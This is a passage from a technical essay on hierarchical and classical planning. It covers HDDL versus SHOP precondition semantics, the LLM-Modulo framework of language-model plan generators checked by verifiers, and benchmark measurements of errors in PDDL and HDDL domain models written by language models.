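Methods can have preconditions too. The empty method would be harmless here if it had the precondition at(?p, ?d), because the planner could then drop a delivery only if the package was already at its destination. But planners differ on when such a precondition must be true, and Oates (2026) explains in *But It Was True When I Checked* how this changes the set of valid plans.

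In Oates's example, a robot has to ship an order and maintain its loading bay, and the two tasks may overlap. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. The shipping method consists of loading and dispatching the order, and its precondition is that the bay is open.

In SHOP and its successors, the precondition must hold immediately before the first action that the method produces, so the bay has to be open when loading starts. HDDL instead turns the precondition into an extra action without effects and places it before the method's other subtasks. Actions from other tasks can come between this check and those subtasks, so the robot can check that the bay is open, close it, load and dispatch the order, and then reopen it. In a slightly larger version of the example, with five actions, 30 orderings satisfy the ordering constraints. All 30 are valid under HDDL's rule, but only 19 are valid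 under SHOP's.

In totally ordered domains the two readings agree, because unrelated actions cannot intervene. In partially ordered domains, a plan's validity depends on the verifier as well as the file. According to Oates, verifiers based on parsing follow SHOP's reading, while those that compile preconditions into extra actions follow HDDL's. An HDDL file does not record which reading its author intended, and Oates suggests letting authors declare it. Until they can, a person or language model used to SHOP's reading may write a file that permits more plans than intended.

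HDDL's designers knew about the stricter reading but chose the weaker one because they saw no easy way to translate the stricter one into ordinary HTN planning. Oates has found a translation and proved it correct with the proof checker Lean. The translation adds two facts, *free* and *lock*. Checking a precondition replaces *free* with *lock*, which blocks every unrelated action until the method's first action runs and restores *free*. HDDL planners can therefore enforce SHOP's stricter reading without being modified.

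Even under SHOP's reading, the bay has to be open only for the first action. Both readings allow maintenance to close the bay after the robot loads the order and before dispatch. A safer domain model would make the open bay a precondition of the load and dispatch operators, so that no executable plan could ship through a closed bay under either reading. This protection is missing if a language model puts a physical requirement in a method rather than in the operators because the English description mentions it there ("to ship an order when the bay is open, ...").

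### Methods as advice or policy

Many planning researchers would object that judging a method by its effects misunderstands what methods are for. This objection has two versions, which have different consequences.

Methods can be seen as advice that helps a planner find a solution faster. Höller and colleagues report that researchers saw hierarchies almost exclusively this way around 2000, and Georgievski and Aiello recount a dispute after SHOP's disqualification over whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating. If methods are advice, the underlying problem is a classical one with its own goal, and bad advice slows the planner or hides good plans. But this defence requires a goal, and without one, the plan that leaves both packages in the truck is still a solution.

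The other view is that methods are policy. A company may want each customer's package to travel separately, or a driver to inspect the truck before every trip. An inspection need not change any fact in the model, in which case a test of effects can't detect whether it happened. Such a test could also approve the six-action plan, which puts both packages at C but breaks the rule about separate trips. On this view, a plan must follow the procedure, and derivability establishes that it does, as the file defines that procedure. In line with this view, *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) classifies HTN tasks as procedural goals, which specify what to do, rather than declarative goals, which specify a state to reach.

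This second view is right about inspections, and it shows that derivability can be worth having even when a classical goal is available. But many tasks have both a procedure and a purpose. In a delivery, for example, the customer may not care about the route but does care whether the package arrives. Rizzo and colleagues built an agent that steers a simulated boat to rescue tsunami survivors. They added a "succeeded" condition to its goals, which ordinary HTN tasks lack, because a goal may come true before the plan has finished.

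A method can be wrong even when we treat it as policy. The company's policy exists outside the domain file, in a manual or somebody's head, and a language model can copy it wrongly. If the model leaves the inspection out of the method, a verifier will accept plans in which nobody inspects the truck and reject plans that follow the company's actual rule.

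## The LLM-Modulo argument and where its verifier's model comes from

If a domain model leaves out the truck inspection that a company's manual requires, someone has to compare the domain model with the manual to find the omission. In a well-known proposal for pairing language models with plan verifiers, a human expert does this. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes plans and external programs called critics check them. The system returns a plan only when the critics that test correctness accept it.

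### The premises

The argument for this design has four premises:

1. Language models cannot reliably produce plans that work.
2. They cannot reliably check plans either, so having them criticise their own plans does not solve the problem.
3. They are good sources of approximate knowledge, including rough plans and descriptions of actions.
4. Sound external critics can check every plan that a language model proposes.

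The premise about critics is enough to establish the guarantee. The other premises explain why the critics are necessary and why the language model is worth including.

Kambhampati and colleagues based their claim about planning partly on how language models compute. A model spends a fixed amount of time on each token (a word or piece of a word) however hard the question is, so they thought it could not be reasoning in a principled way. They also cited test results, in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, on average, ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 problems in Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a robot arm restacks blocks. When the experimenters gave the same actions and objects misleading names, it solved none. Renaming makes no difference to a symbolic planner, so they suspected that language models were mostly recalling plans they had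 seen.

They based the claim about checking partly on *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), which tested GPT-4 as both planner and verifier on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 at the first attempt, 55 when it could criticise and revise its plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL did the checking instead. GPT-4 approved 92 of its own final plans, 38 of which were invalid. It caught only 7 of the 45 invalid final plans, but this understates how well it detected invalid plans, because the loop replaced any plan it rejected, so the final plans were mostly ones it had already approved.

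Later evidence weakens this premise. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the action definitions and had it work through each plan in prose, much as VAL does. Gemini's accuracy in Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with no external verifier. On a hard set of Logistics problems, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, it rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. A language model can be a useful verifier, but it still makes mistakes, so its approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is valid.

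To support the claim about knowledge, Kambhampati and colleagues distinguished knowing the available actions (and, in hierarchical planning, the methods) from assembling them into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. They thought language models were good at supplying the knowledge and bad at the assembly, and that people confused the two because many plans, such as a general outline for a wedding, never have to be carried out as written. But they said that anyone who uses a language model this way must "relax the correctness requirements of that knowledge". That condition applies to domain models, which consist of such knowledge.

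### The loop

The system works through these steps:

1. A user states the problem, perhaps with a language model's help in filling gaps.
2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. Other components, often language models too, translate the plan into the notation each critic needs.
4. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct. For a PDDL problem, the main one can be VAL. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences, and these can be language models.
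5. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

Feedback can be as short as "no, try again" or list everything wrong with the plan. In the 2023 Blocksworld experiment, GPT-4 solved 74% of problems when VAL reported only whether each plan was valid, and 86% when VAL also identified the first error. Listing all the errors brought no further gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from rejecting bad plans and asking again.

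Kambhampati and colleagues say that the system's soundness comes from its hard critics. A weak language model may use many rounds or never find an answer, but the system won't return a plan that a hard critic rejects. Completeness depends on the language model, because the system can't return a plan that the model never proposes. If no plan passes, the loop runs out of rounds, which doesn't show that the problem has no solution.

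Translation leaves a smaller gap in the guarantee. If the language model writes its plan in English and VAL checks a PDDL translation, the proof covers only the translation. The system can close this gap by executing the translated plan instead of the original.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary planner could solve Blocksworld with a tiny fraction of the resources. They designed the loop for problems that cannot be expressed in a planner's input language, and compared it to NASA mission planning, in which several specialists each confirm that they have no objection to a plan.

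### Results with critics that people had written

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported the original results. With VAL's feedback, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics. It reached only about 10% in the version of Blocksworld with misleading names, because the language model had trouble producing plausible plans for VAL to check. Kambhampati and colleagues noted that even there, any plan the system returned was "guaranteed correct by its model".

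The percentages also depend on the verifier's domain model, because the experimenters used the same model to accept plans and to count successes. A mistake in it would therefore not have lowered the scores. This was reasonable for Blocksworld, whose domain model people wrote and have used for decades, but it means the experiments tested the generator and not the verifier's guarantee.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and spends more computation on harder problems. That undercut the argument from fixed time per token. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that an early version, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems by itself. They then tried harder problems, with and without an external verifier:

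| Problems | o1-preview alone | With a verifier | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 Blocksworld problems needing at least 20 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 |
| 55 Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes around a grid) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 |
| 50 graph-colouring problems | 64% | 94% | 10 |
| 180 travel-planning requests | 10% | 65% | 10 |
| 200 trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 |

Adding the verifier improved results in every case but raised the cost. The cost of the Blocksworld tests rose from $52 to $139, and the experimenters stopped the ten-city trip tests after four rounds because they had already cost $535. Sometimes a cheap model in a loop with a verifier was more accurate and cost less than another model alone. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a verifier reached 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

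Language models have become much better planners since then, so the title "LLMs Can't Plan" is out of date. The argument for the loop can still hold, because it requires only that the generator sometimes makes mistakes. Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as a better but still fallible generator that could replace the language model in the same framework.

### Travel critics written by a language model

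Travel planning has no standard domain model, so someone has to write the critics. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports results on a benchmark of 180 requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. GPT-4-Turbo alone produced an acceptable itinerary for 4.4% of the requests. With critics and up to ten rounds, it did so for 20.6%.

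The critics in this loop enforced the same constraints that the benchmark used to grade plans. Some were hard constraints, such as the budget, and others were common-sense constraints, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant every day. The loop therefore couldn't pass a plan that the benchmark would fail, but outside a benchmark, nobody has a set of grading rules to give the critics.

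One of the study's side experiments shows that an incomplete set of critics can approve unacceptable plans. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and only the hard-constraint critics, about ten of 180 requests (5.6%) produced itineraries that met all the hard constraints, but only about three (1.6%) produced itineraries that also met the common-sense constraints. The other seven or so itineraries were unacceptable even though each critic was right about its own constraint.

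The researchers also asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics. They described each critic's purpose, the itinerary's format, and the available data and functions. The model wrote code for eight critics, including ones for budget, transport and room type, and the researchers compared this code with the benchmark's. After small fixes, typically to syntax and function calls, the new critics worked as well as the old ones.

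Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, extended the study to four scheduling domains. The largest gain was in trip planning, where GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40%. The critics in the loop were again the benchmarks' own. They tested generated critics separately, with similar results. In the abstract, they promise that every output is "guaranteed correct". They later write that every solution is "deemed correct by the critics", which is more accurate.

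These results are encouraging for model-written critics, but the comparison needed existing critics to check them against. A compiler can detect a faulty function call, but it would not detect that a budget critic fails to multiply the air fare by the number of travellers. Such a critic would approve holidays a family could not afford.

### Forty-one actions and their corrections

For PDDL domains, Kambhampati and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by members of the same group. Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write operators for three domains in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023). Logistics and Tyreworld (changing a tyre) came from planning competitions. The third, Household, involved a one-armed robot with 22 skills.

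GPT-4 wrote one operator at a time. Each prompt contained two Blocksworld operators as examples, a description of the domain, a description of the action and a list of the predicates so far, to which GPT-4 could add. The researchers then repeated the whole process with the full list of predicates, because a predicate invented for one action can also be needed in the conditions for another. For instance, a predicate created for opening furniture can be used to specify that a robot can't take something out of a closed cupboard.

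Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked every correction the operators needed:

| Domain | Operators | Parameters, preconditions and effects | Errors by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 |

The older GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors on the same task. GPT-4's 59 errors include some harmless ones, such as a precondition that another already implied. Its errors were concentrated in Household, at more than two per operator. GPT-4 may have seen PDDL files for the two competition domains in training. If so, Household is the better guide to how it would have handled a new domain.

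Only three of the 59 errors were syntax errors, which the validator found. In one case it reported that a predicate needed a piece of furniture where GPT-4 had supplied a small household object. The other 56 were factual errors, and people had to find them. The operator for picking up an object did not account for anything stacked on top of it. Blended food could still be picked up because a delete effect was missing, as in the faulty drive operator. Both errors in Logistics were missing preconditions for flying. Neither the departure point nor the destination had to be an airport, so a validator would accept a plan that flew a plane to a post office.

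GPT-4 corrected errors well once someone pointed them out in English. It fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. One of the three extra messages repeated an earlier complaint, and the other two dealt with new errors that GPT-4 introduced while fixing old ones.

The researchers then used the corrected domain models on 48 tasks. An ordinary planner, Fast Downward, found valid plans for 95% of the Household tasks and all of the Logistics tasks, and its few failures came from mistranslated goals. GPT-4 with feedback from VAL solved 48% of the Household tasks and 33% of the Logistics tasks, while GPT-4 alone solved 15% and 0%. Because the domain models already included human corrections, these figures don't measure how often plans from the original files would have failed.

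Kambhampati and colleagues built this arrangement into LLM-Modulo. An expert works with the language model on the domain model and approves the result once per domain, after which people are no longer involved.

### Without the sign-off

Let Acc be the set of plans the critics accept, Valid(D) the plans that are valid according to the domain model D, and Works the plans that succeed in the intended environment. The argument needs

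Acc ⊆ Valid(D) ⊆ Works.

VAL establishes the left-hand inclusion whatever D contains. The right-hand inclusion holds only if D is not over-permissive, which in LLM-Modulo depends on the expert. "Sound critic" can refer to the left-hand inclusion alone or to the whole chain, so it is easy to claim the whole chain after proving only the left-hand inclusion.

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have a strong incentive to leave them out. *LLM+AL* (2025) notes that PDDL experts had to make many manual corrections to GPT-4's domain descriptions, and that other researchers avoid the expense of human feedback by having language models revise their own output. *PDDLCoder* (2026), which presents a system of agents for writing PDDL, cites a 2025 pipeline whose title describes planning "without experts".

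Suppose we remove only the expert from the 2023 experiment. The validator still catches the three syntax errors, but up to 56 other errors stay in the file, and VAL checks plans against that file as rigorously as before. The premise about sound critics then fails, since Acc ⊆ Valid(D) still holds but nothing supports Valid(D) ⊆ Works. That support is missing because, under the framework's premise about approximate knowledge, a language model's description of the actions is a guess that someone has to check, and the experiment no longer has anyone to check it.

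The results of Bohnet and colleagues don't establish that a language model could give the approval instead, because their method relied on supplying explicit preconditions and a procedure for applying them. They point out that planning problems come with rules that a checker can follow. A reviewer who compares a domain model with an English description has no such rules, and if the reviewer is the same language model that wrote the domain model, it may misread the description the same way again. Automated tests can do some of the reviewing, but their expected results must also come from a reliable source.

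Other recent work relies on people for the domain. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes human experts as still necessary when language models help build domain models. The LLM-Modulo experiment in *SokoBench* (2026) uses a domain file that people wrote and verified, and the language model writes only the problem file. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) has language models write planning programs and machine-checked proofs, but supplies the formal domain in the prompt.

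### The case for signing off once

Defenders of LLM-Modulo can reply that they never proposed to drop the expert, so the objection applies to pipelines that still claim a guarantee after removing that person. This seems right about the 2024 position paper, which qualifies its claim with "by its model" and assigns the sign-off to a human. It seems less right about the abstract that promises correct output without qualification.

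They can add that checking a domain model is a good use of an expert's time. Guan and colleagues argue that it is no harder than checking plans, because anyone who checks a plan has to keep the actions' preconditions and effects in mind. A correction to an operator also applies to every later plan. Reviewing 41 operators may take at least as much work as reviewing plans for 48 tasks, but it takes far less than reviewing plans for ten thousand.

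This is a strong reply if experts find the errors, but the 2023 experiment did not measure how often they do. It counted only the errors that annotators corrected, so any they overlooked are missing. Guan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could act on corrections, and left helping users find errors to other research. They also wanted people who don't know PDDL to be able to review the file by reading the language model's English translation of it. A fluent translation could hide an error. If it describes the action as "fly the plane from one airport to another", the user will approve a file that lets the plane fly between any two addresses.

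Kambhampati's more recent work reduces what the reviewer has to read. The paper *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, has a language model write verifiers from a policy document, such as the rulebook for a telephone company's customer-service agent. The verifiers check another model's reasoning and actions as it works. On a telecom benchmark, they raised the task completion rate of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, from 32% to 87%. So model-written verifiers can be very useful in practice, whether or not they come with a guarantee.

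Bhat and colleagues also offer a version with a formal guarantee, which uses the proof checker Lean. The language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then the verifiers, then proofs that each verifier accepts exactly what its rule in the specification allows. People need to check only the specification, not the verifiers' code. They state that the guarantee does not cover mistakes in extracting the verifiers' inputs from the model's reasoning. They also rightly point out that writing verifiers by hand does not formally guarantee that they match the policy.

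A person still has to judge whether the specification matches the policy. If the trucking company's manual requires an inspection "before every trip", a trip could mean each drive or each complete delivery. A language model could formalise either reading and prove its verifier correct, but someone would still have to ask the company which it meant.

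## Errors measured in operators and methods written by language models

Guan and colleagues had graduate students mark every error in GPT-4's 41 operators. Marking errors by hand is impractical for thousands of generated domain models, so most later experimenters have used a program to compare each model with a reference model. The error rates they report depend partly on what the program counts as a match.

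### Comparing a generated domain with a reference model

The simplest comparison counts, for each operator, the predicates that appear in only one of the two versions. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) defined such a count in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, but argued that it measures quality poorly. Some differences are harmless. If an operator requires a depot to be in a certain city, and no action can change that, listing the same fact among the operator's effects adds to the count but changes no plan. Other differences are small but serious, such as the single missing delete effect in the faulty drive operator.

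They proposed comparing plans instead, with a measure called heuristic domain equivalence (HDE). It works like this:

1. Take some problems that have solutions in the reference domain, and pair each one with the generated domain as well.
2. Run a planner on both versions of each problem and collect up to 100 of the shortest plans from each.
3. Use VAL to check the reference domain's plans in the generated domain, and the generated domain's plans in the reference domain.

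In 2024 a generated domain passed only if every plan was valid in both domains. Two years later Oswald and colleagues turned the test into a score. Let D be the reference domain and D′ the generated one, let P and P′ be the plans collected from each, and let Valid(D) again be the set of plans that are valid in D. For one problem,

HDE = ½ · |P ∩ Valid(D′)| / |P| + ½ · |P′ ∩ Valid(D)| / |P′|.

The second half counts as zero if the generated domain yields no plans. The domain's score is the average over all the problems. A low first half indicates that the domain is too restrictive, and a low second half indicates that it is too permissive.

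The truck problem shows how the halves respond to different faults. The correct domain has two shortest plans, which differ only in which package comes off first. If we collect only the shortest plans from each domain, three faulty domains score as follows:

| Fault in the generated domain | Reference plans it accepts | Its own plans that work in the reference | HDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive leaves the truck at its old location too | 2 of 2 | 2 of 70 | 51% |
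| The truck can hold only one package | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 50% |
| Unload never puts the package anywhere | 0 of 2 | No plans | 0% |

The first two domains get almost the same score, but nearly all the plans from one are impossible, while the only flaw in the other's plans is an extra truck trip. A reader therefore can't infer from an average score of 72% how often an accepted plan would fail.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the domains are equivalent either, as Oswald and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, because it covers only some plans for some problems. For example, load might lack its delete effect, so that a package still counts as on the ground at A after the driver has loaded it. If the truck and four packages start at A and all four packages must go to C, every shortest plan has four loads, one drive and four unloads. The driver can load and unload the packages in any order, which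 makes 24 × 24 = 576 shortest plans, the same in both domains. If a planner returns 100 of them from each domain, the faulty domain will score 100%.

HDE also works only if the generated domain has the same action names and parameters as the reference domain, and the predicates used in the problem files. Experimenters have to supply these in the prompt, so the language model is reconstructing a known domain rather than designing one.

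### From single operators to whole domains

In their 2024 experiments, Oswald and colleagues tested StarCoder and six LLaMA models on nine domains. Each model rewrote one operator at a time, while the other operators in the domain stayed correct. The best model, LLaMA-2-70B, produced valid PDDL 94% of the time but matched the reference only 25% of the time. If errors in different operators were independent, it would get a whole four-operator domain right about once in 256 attempts. Its most common failure, at 44% of all outputs, was a domain in which the planner found no plan, which a user would notice at once.

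In the 2026 experiments, Oswald and colleagues had newer models write all the operators in eight small domains, each with two to four operators. The domains included Blocksworld and two new ones, bloxorz and checkers, that none of the models had seen in training. The experimenters ran 20 trials for each combination of model, domain and type of feedback, ten with terse descriptions and ten with detailed ones. They measured HDE on five problems per domain that they had not used for feedback.

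The experiment used two kinds of feedback. The first reports known good plans that the generated domain rejects, which can reveal over-restriction but not the faulty drive. The second uses landmarks, which can expose over-permissive errors. A landmark in this experiment is a set of actions of which every working plan must include at least one. In the truck problem, the truck has to carry p2 away from B, so drive(t, B, A) and drive(t, B, C) together form a landmark. With the faulty drive, the truck can go from A to B and, since it is also still at A, from A to C, without ever leaving B. Of the 70 shortest plans in that domain, 49 include neither action. The system can show the language model one of these plans and point out that it should include at least one of the two.

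Some versions of the system sent one randomly chosen message per round. Others searched, trying several messages and continuing from the most promising domain. Together with the baseline, that made seven set-ups:

| Model | Mean HDE without feedback | Best mean with feedback | Perfect runs without feedback | Most perfect runs with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 54% | 72% | 17 of 160 | 35 of 160 |
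| gpt-5-nano | 46% | 66% | 30 of 160 | 46 of 160 |
| deepseek-chat | 44% | 51% | 13 of 160 | 22 of 160 |

(The best mean and the most perfect runs came from different set-ups.)

Feedback clearly helped, but even in the best case fewer than a third of the domains matched the reference on every plan. The smaller gpt-5-nano produced more perfect domains than gpt-5-mini even though its average was lower, which is another reason not to rely on the average alone.

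No type of feedback worked best in every domain, and combining types could make results worse. In the hiking domain, gpt-5-mini averaged 90% with randomly chosen messages about rejected plans, but 77% when landmark messages were mixed in. A domain's size did not reliably predict its difficulty. One of the two Pac-Man domains has only two operators, yet only one of 420 runs produced a perfect version of it. Even for Blocksworld, which appears in textbooks and widely online, gpt-5-mini wrote a perfect domain in only 27 of 140 runs.

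With both kinds of feedback and search, gpt-5-mini produced at least one perfect version of every domain in 20 tries. Oswald and colleagues call this an important result, and it shows that the model could write each domain correctly. But a user without a reference domain would not know which of the 20 files to keep. The good plans and landmarks also came from the reference domain, so the gains apply to people who already have reliable test material.

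### Files that parse and files that are right

Eight domains are a small sample, and Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a larger one for *TEXT2WORLD*. They gathered 1,801 PDDL files from planning competitions and public repositories, removed duplicates, oversized files and files that did not parse, then selected 103 domains by hand. They used two as prompt examples and the other 101 for testing. Computer science graduates wrote an English description of each domain, deliberately leaving out explicit preconditions and effects.

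Hu and colleagues scored each operator's preconditions and effects separately, using F1 instead of HDE. For preconditions, F1 combines the share of generated preconditions that are in the reference with the share of reference preconditions that the model generated, and it works the same way for effects. The researchers also let each model correct its syntax up to three times, using a parser's error messages.

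At a workshop of the 2026 ICAPS conference on automated planning, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, reported a rerun of the benchmark with nine newer models, clearer error messages and prompts that included two worked examples. They compared writing the whole domain at once with writing one operator at a time and with writing each operator in stages. Some of the best results from both studies, after corrections, are:

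| Model | Study | Files that parse | F1, preconditions | F1, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hu and colleagues | 75.2% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hu and colleagues | 89.1% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in stages | Tantakoun and colleagues | 97.0% | 70.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one operator at a time | Tantakoun and colleagues | 99.0% | 69.4% | 75.8% |

Files that don't parse appear to count as zero in the F1 averages, so GPT-4o lost many of its points to syntax errors. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's files parsed, and it still scored only 69.4% on preconditions. By then the models could write PDDL that a planner would load, but the contents matched the reference much less reliably.

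In *ALPSBench*, another 2026 workshop paper, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues tried to remove two weaknesses of the earlier benchmarks. Language models may have memorised published domains, and many domain files from public repositories come without problem files, which makes it hard to confirm that they support working plans. The researchers therefore wrote 24 new domains by hand. They gave the language models the types and predicates, and varied how much they revealed about each action.

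The 16 easier domains were scored with the original pass-or-fail version of HDE. Given one-line descriptions of the actions, gpt-5-mini wrote files that always parsed, but only four of the 16 domains passed. With only the actions' names and parameters, four or five passed, depending on the procedure. gpt-5-mini, the best of the nine models, thus failed on roughly 70% to 75% of these domains, which its makers could not have included in its training data.

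The eight hardest domains use features that the plan-collecting software can't handle, such as conditional effects. For these, the researchers took one plan from the reference version of each problem and one from the generated version, then checked each plan in the other version. The best model on this test, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the reference on 34.4% of 32 problems. Across all nine models, the most common mismatch was an over-permissive generated domain, meaning the reference's plan worked in the generated domain but the generated domain's plan failed in the reference. Tantakoun and colleagues attribute this to missing preconditions.

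In 2024, more than half of LLaMA-2-70B's failures were domains that yielded no plan. The newer models more often wrote faulty domains that still yield a plan. This failure is worse because a validator using the same domain will accept the plan. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish a trend, but one would expect this change as models get good enough to avoid obvious failures.

More capable models have appeared since these tests, so the percentages probably overstate how often current models make errors. Greater ability helps less when the description never mentioned the missing precondition.

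In robotics, *SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 30 drone domains, covering jobs such as inspection, delivery and surveillance, and used it to test GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-Chat. It scores the two directions of error separately. "Feasibility" is whether the generated domain's plans work in the reference domain, so it is the relevant measure for accepted plans that fail. "Interpretability" is whether the reference plan works in the generated domain. The two measures correspond to the two halves of HDE.

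### What the wrong operators look like

A parser can detect some errors. Tantakoun and colleagues give an example in which the operator lift requires a crate to be clear. The predicate "clear" applies to surfaces, and the file does not define a crate as a kind of surface, so the parser rejects it. They call such mistakes "semantic errors", but detecting them requires no knowledge of how crates behave, unlike detecting a missing precondition. Huang and colleagues' syntax checker also catches an error in a drone domain, where an expression adds the number of drones in a region to the statement that some object is a drone.

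Hu and colleagues reproduce a more instructive file, for a robot that moves over a grid and cleans floor tiles. The parser rejected it at the first line because it began with an operator and lacked the header that every PDDL domain needs. With shorter variable names, the operator for moving up is:

```
(:action up
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - tile)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?from)
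                     (up ?to ?from) (clear ?to))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?r ?from))
               (robot-at ?r ?to)))
```

Adding the header fixes the syntax error. But the robot can enter only a clear tile, and the tile stays clear after the robot enters it, so in a problem with two robots, both could stand on the same tile. If "clear" is supposed to mean that no robot is on the tile, the operator should also delete "clear" for the new tile and add it for the old one. The operator is correct as written if "clear" means only that no furniture is in the way. The English description defines a clear tile as one the robot can move to, which fits either reading.

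To find out which errors were typical, Hu and colleagues went through the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hand. It had written 101 domains after seeing two examples. They judged 24 correct and found syntax errors in 12 and semantic errors in the other 65. The semantic errors came to 91:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or incorrect precondition | 27 | 30% |
| Incomplete or incorrect effect | 26 | 29% |
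| Superfluous precondition | 10 | 11% |
| Superfluous effect | 6 | 7% |
| Conflict with the description | 13 | 14% |
| Different wording with the same meaning | 9 | 10% |

Omissions and mistakes outnumbered superfluous conditions by more than three to one. A missing precondition or delete effect makes a domain too permissive, so this hand count is consistent with the plan comparisons in *ALPSBench*. However, the count doesn't separate out missing add effects, which usually make a domain too restrictive. By the researchers' definition, the last row contains no real errors.

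Preconditions also scored lower than effects in nearly every test on both benchmarks. Both 2026 papers suggest that this is because people tend to state what an action achieves and leave its conditions implicit. In one of the drone descriptions in *SPAR*, for example, a drone can fly between connected positions, which uses one unit of energy. Any reader would assume that a drone with an empty battery can't take off, but the sentence contains no such condition. A literal translation would subtract the energy and let the drone fly even with an empty battery.

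### Language models as judges of domain models

If language models could recognise these errors, one model could write the domain and another could approve it. Hu and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise them in domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated. They gave a language model, apparently also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the description and the generated PDDL, and asked it to look for semantic errors such as missing preconditions and contradictory effects. Human annotators judged the same domains.

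The model was right 55% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. It found 45% of the faulty domains, and the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 35% of the sound ones. Its agreement with the annotators was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model would be nearly useless as an approval step because it would let through more than half of the faulty domains.

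Newer models did better on an easier version of the task. *ALPSBench* planted errors in single operators of correct domains by adding, removing or reversing a predicate. In the hardest questions, a model had to decide whether there was an error, what type it was and which predicate was responsible. Without worked examples, o4-mini got 30 of 40 completely right, and gpt-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each got 29.

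Missing predicates were harder to detect than added ones. On yes-or-no questions, the nine models averaged 83.0% for added predicates and 70.5% for missing ones. When they had to name the predicate, they averaged 54.9% for added predicates and 44.5% for missing ones. On multiple-choice questions, however, they did better on missing predicates, perhaps because the answer was among the options. In their yes-or-no answers, the models missed 12% of the planted errors and reported errors in about 29% of the operators that had none.

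These results are more encouraging than the 55%, but the test conditions were easier. The domain had at most one error, which a program had chosen at random. A generated domain can have several mutually consistent errors that all come from one misreading of the description, and the judge may misread it the same way. In the floor-cleaning domain, for example, all the move operators treat "clear" identically.

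### Methods

Researchers have measured errors in methods much less than errors in operators. Puerta-Merino and colleagues provide a baseline. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write two complete models, one in flat PDDL and one in hierarchical HDDL, for each of 2,270 problems from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems in English. Gemini filled in a template, a program extracted the pieces and assembled the files, and the planner Aries tried to solve the resulting problems.

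| Stage reached | Flat models | Hierarchical models |
|---|---|---|
| The program extracted every piece | 757 (33.35%) | 903 (39.78%) |
| The planner could load the files | 461 (20.31%) | 30 (1.32%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (17.67%) | 17 (0.75%) |

Puerta-Merino and colleagues sort the failures into four types and illustrate each with a Blocksworld example:

- *Parsing error*: the program can't extract a piece. Gemini describes a parameter as "a table called ?t", which does not fit the template.
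- *Syntax error*: the program assembles the files, but the planner can't load them. An object and a type are both called "block".
- *No plan found*: the planner searches and fails. The operator for stacking blocks lacks the effect that puts one block on the other.
- *Incorrect plan found*: the planner returns a plan that doesn't do the job. The method for moving a block to the table lacks the subtask of unstacking it.

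The planner accepts the last of these models, and no tool reports an error. Its fault is of the same kind as the missing unload in the delivery method. The researchers could count the other three types automatically but not this one, so the bottom row of the table shows only that at most 17.67% of the flat models and 0.75% of the hierarchical ones were faithful. The true shares could be much lower.

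Much of the trouble in the experiment was with the output format, so the results don't show that language models are more than 20 times worse at hierarchical models than at flat ones. More than 60% of the attempts in each mode failed before reaching a planner. In hierarchical mode, the program extracted no complete models for the 600 Blocksworld problems, but it extracted 423 out of 600 for Mystery, which is Blocksworld with misleading names. Gemini is unlikely to have understood the disguised version better, so the output template probably caused most of this difference.

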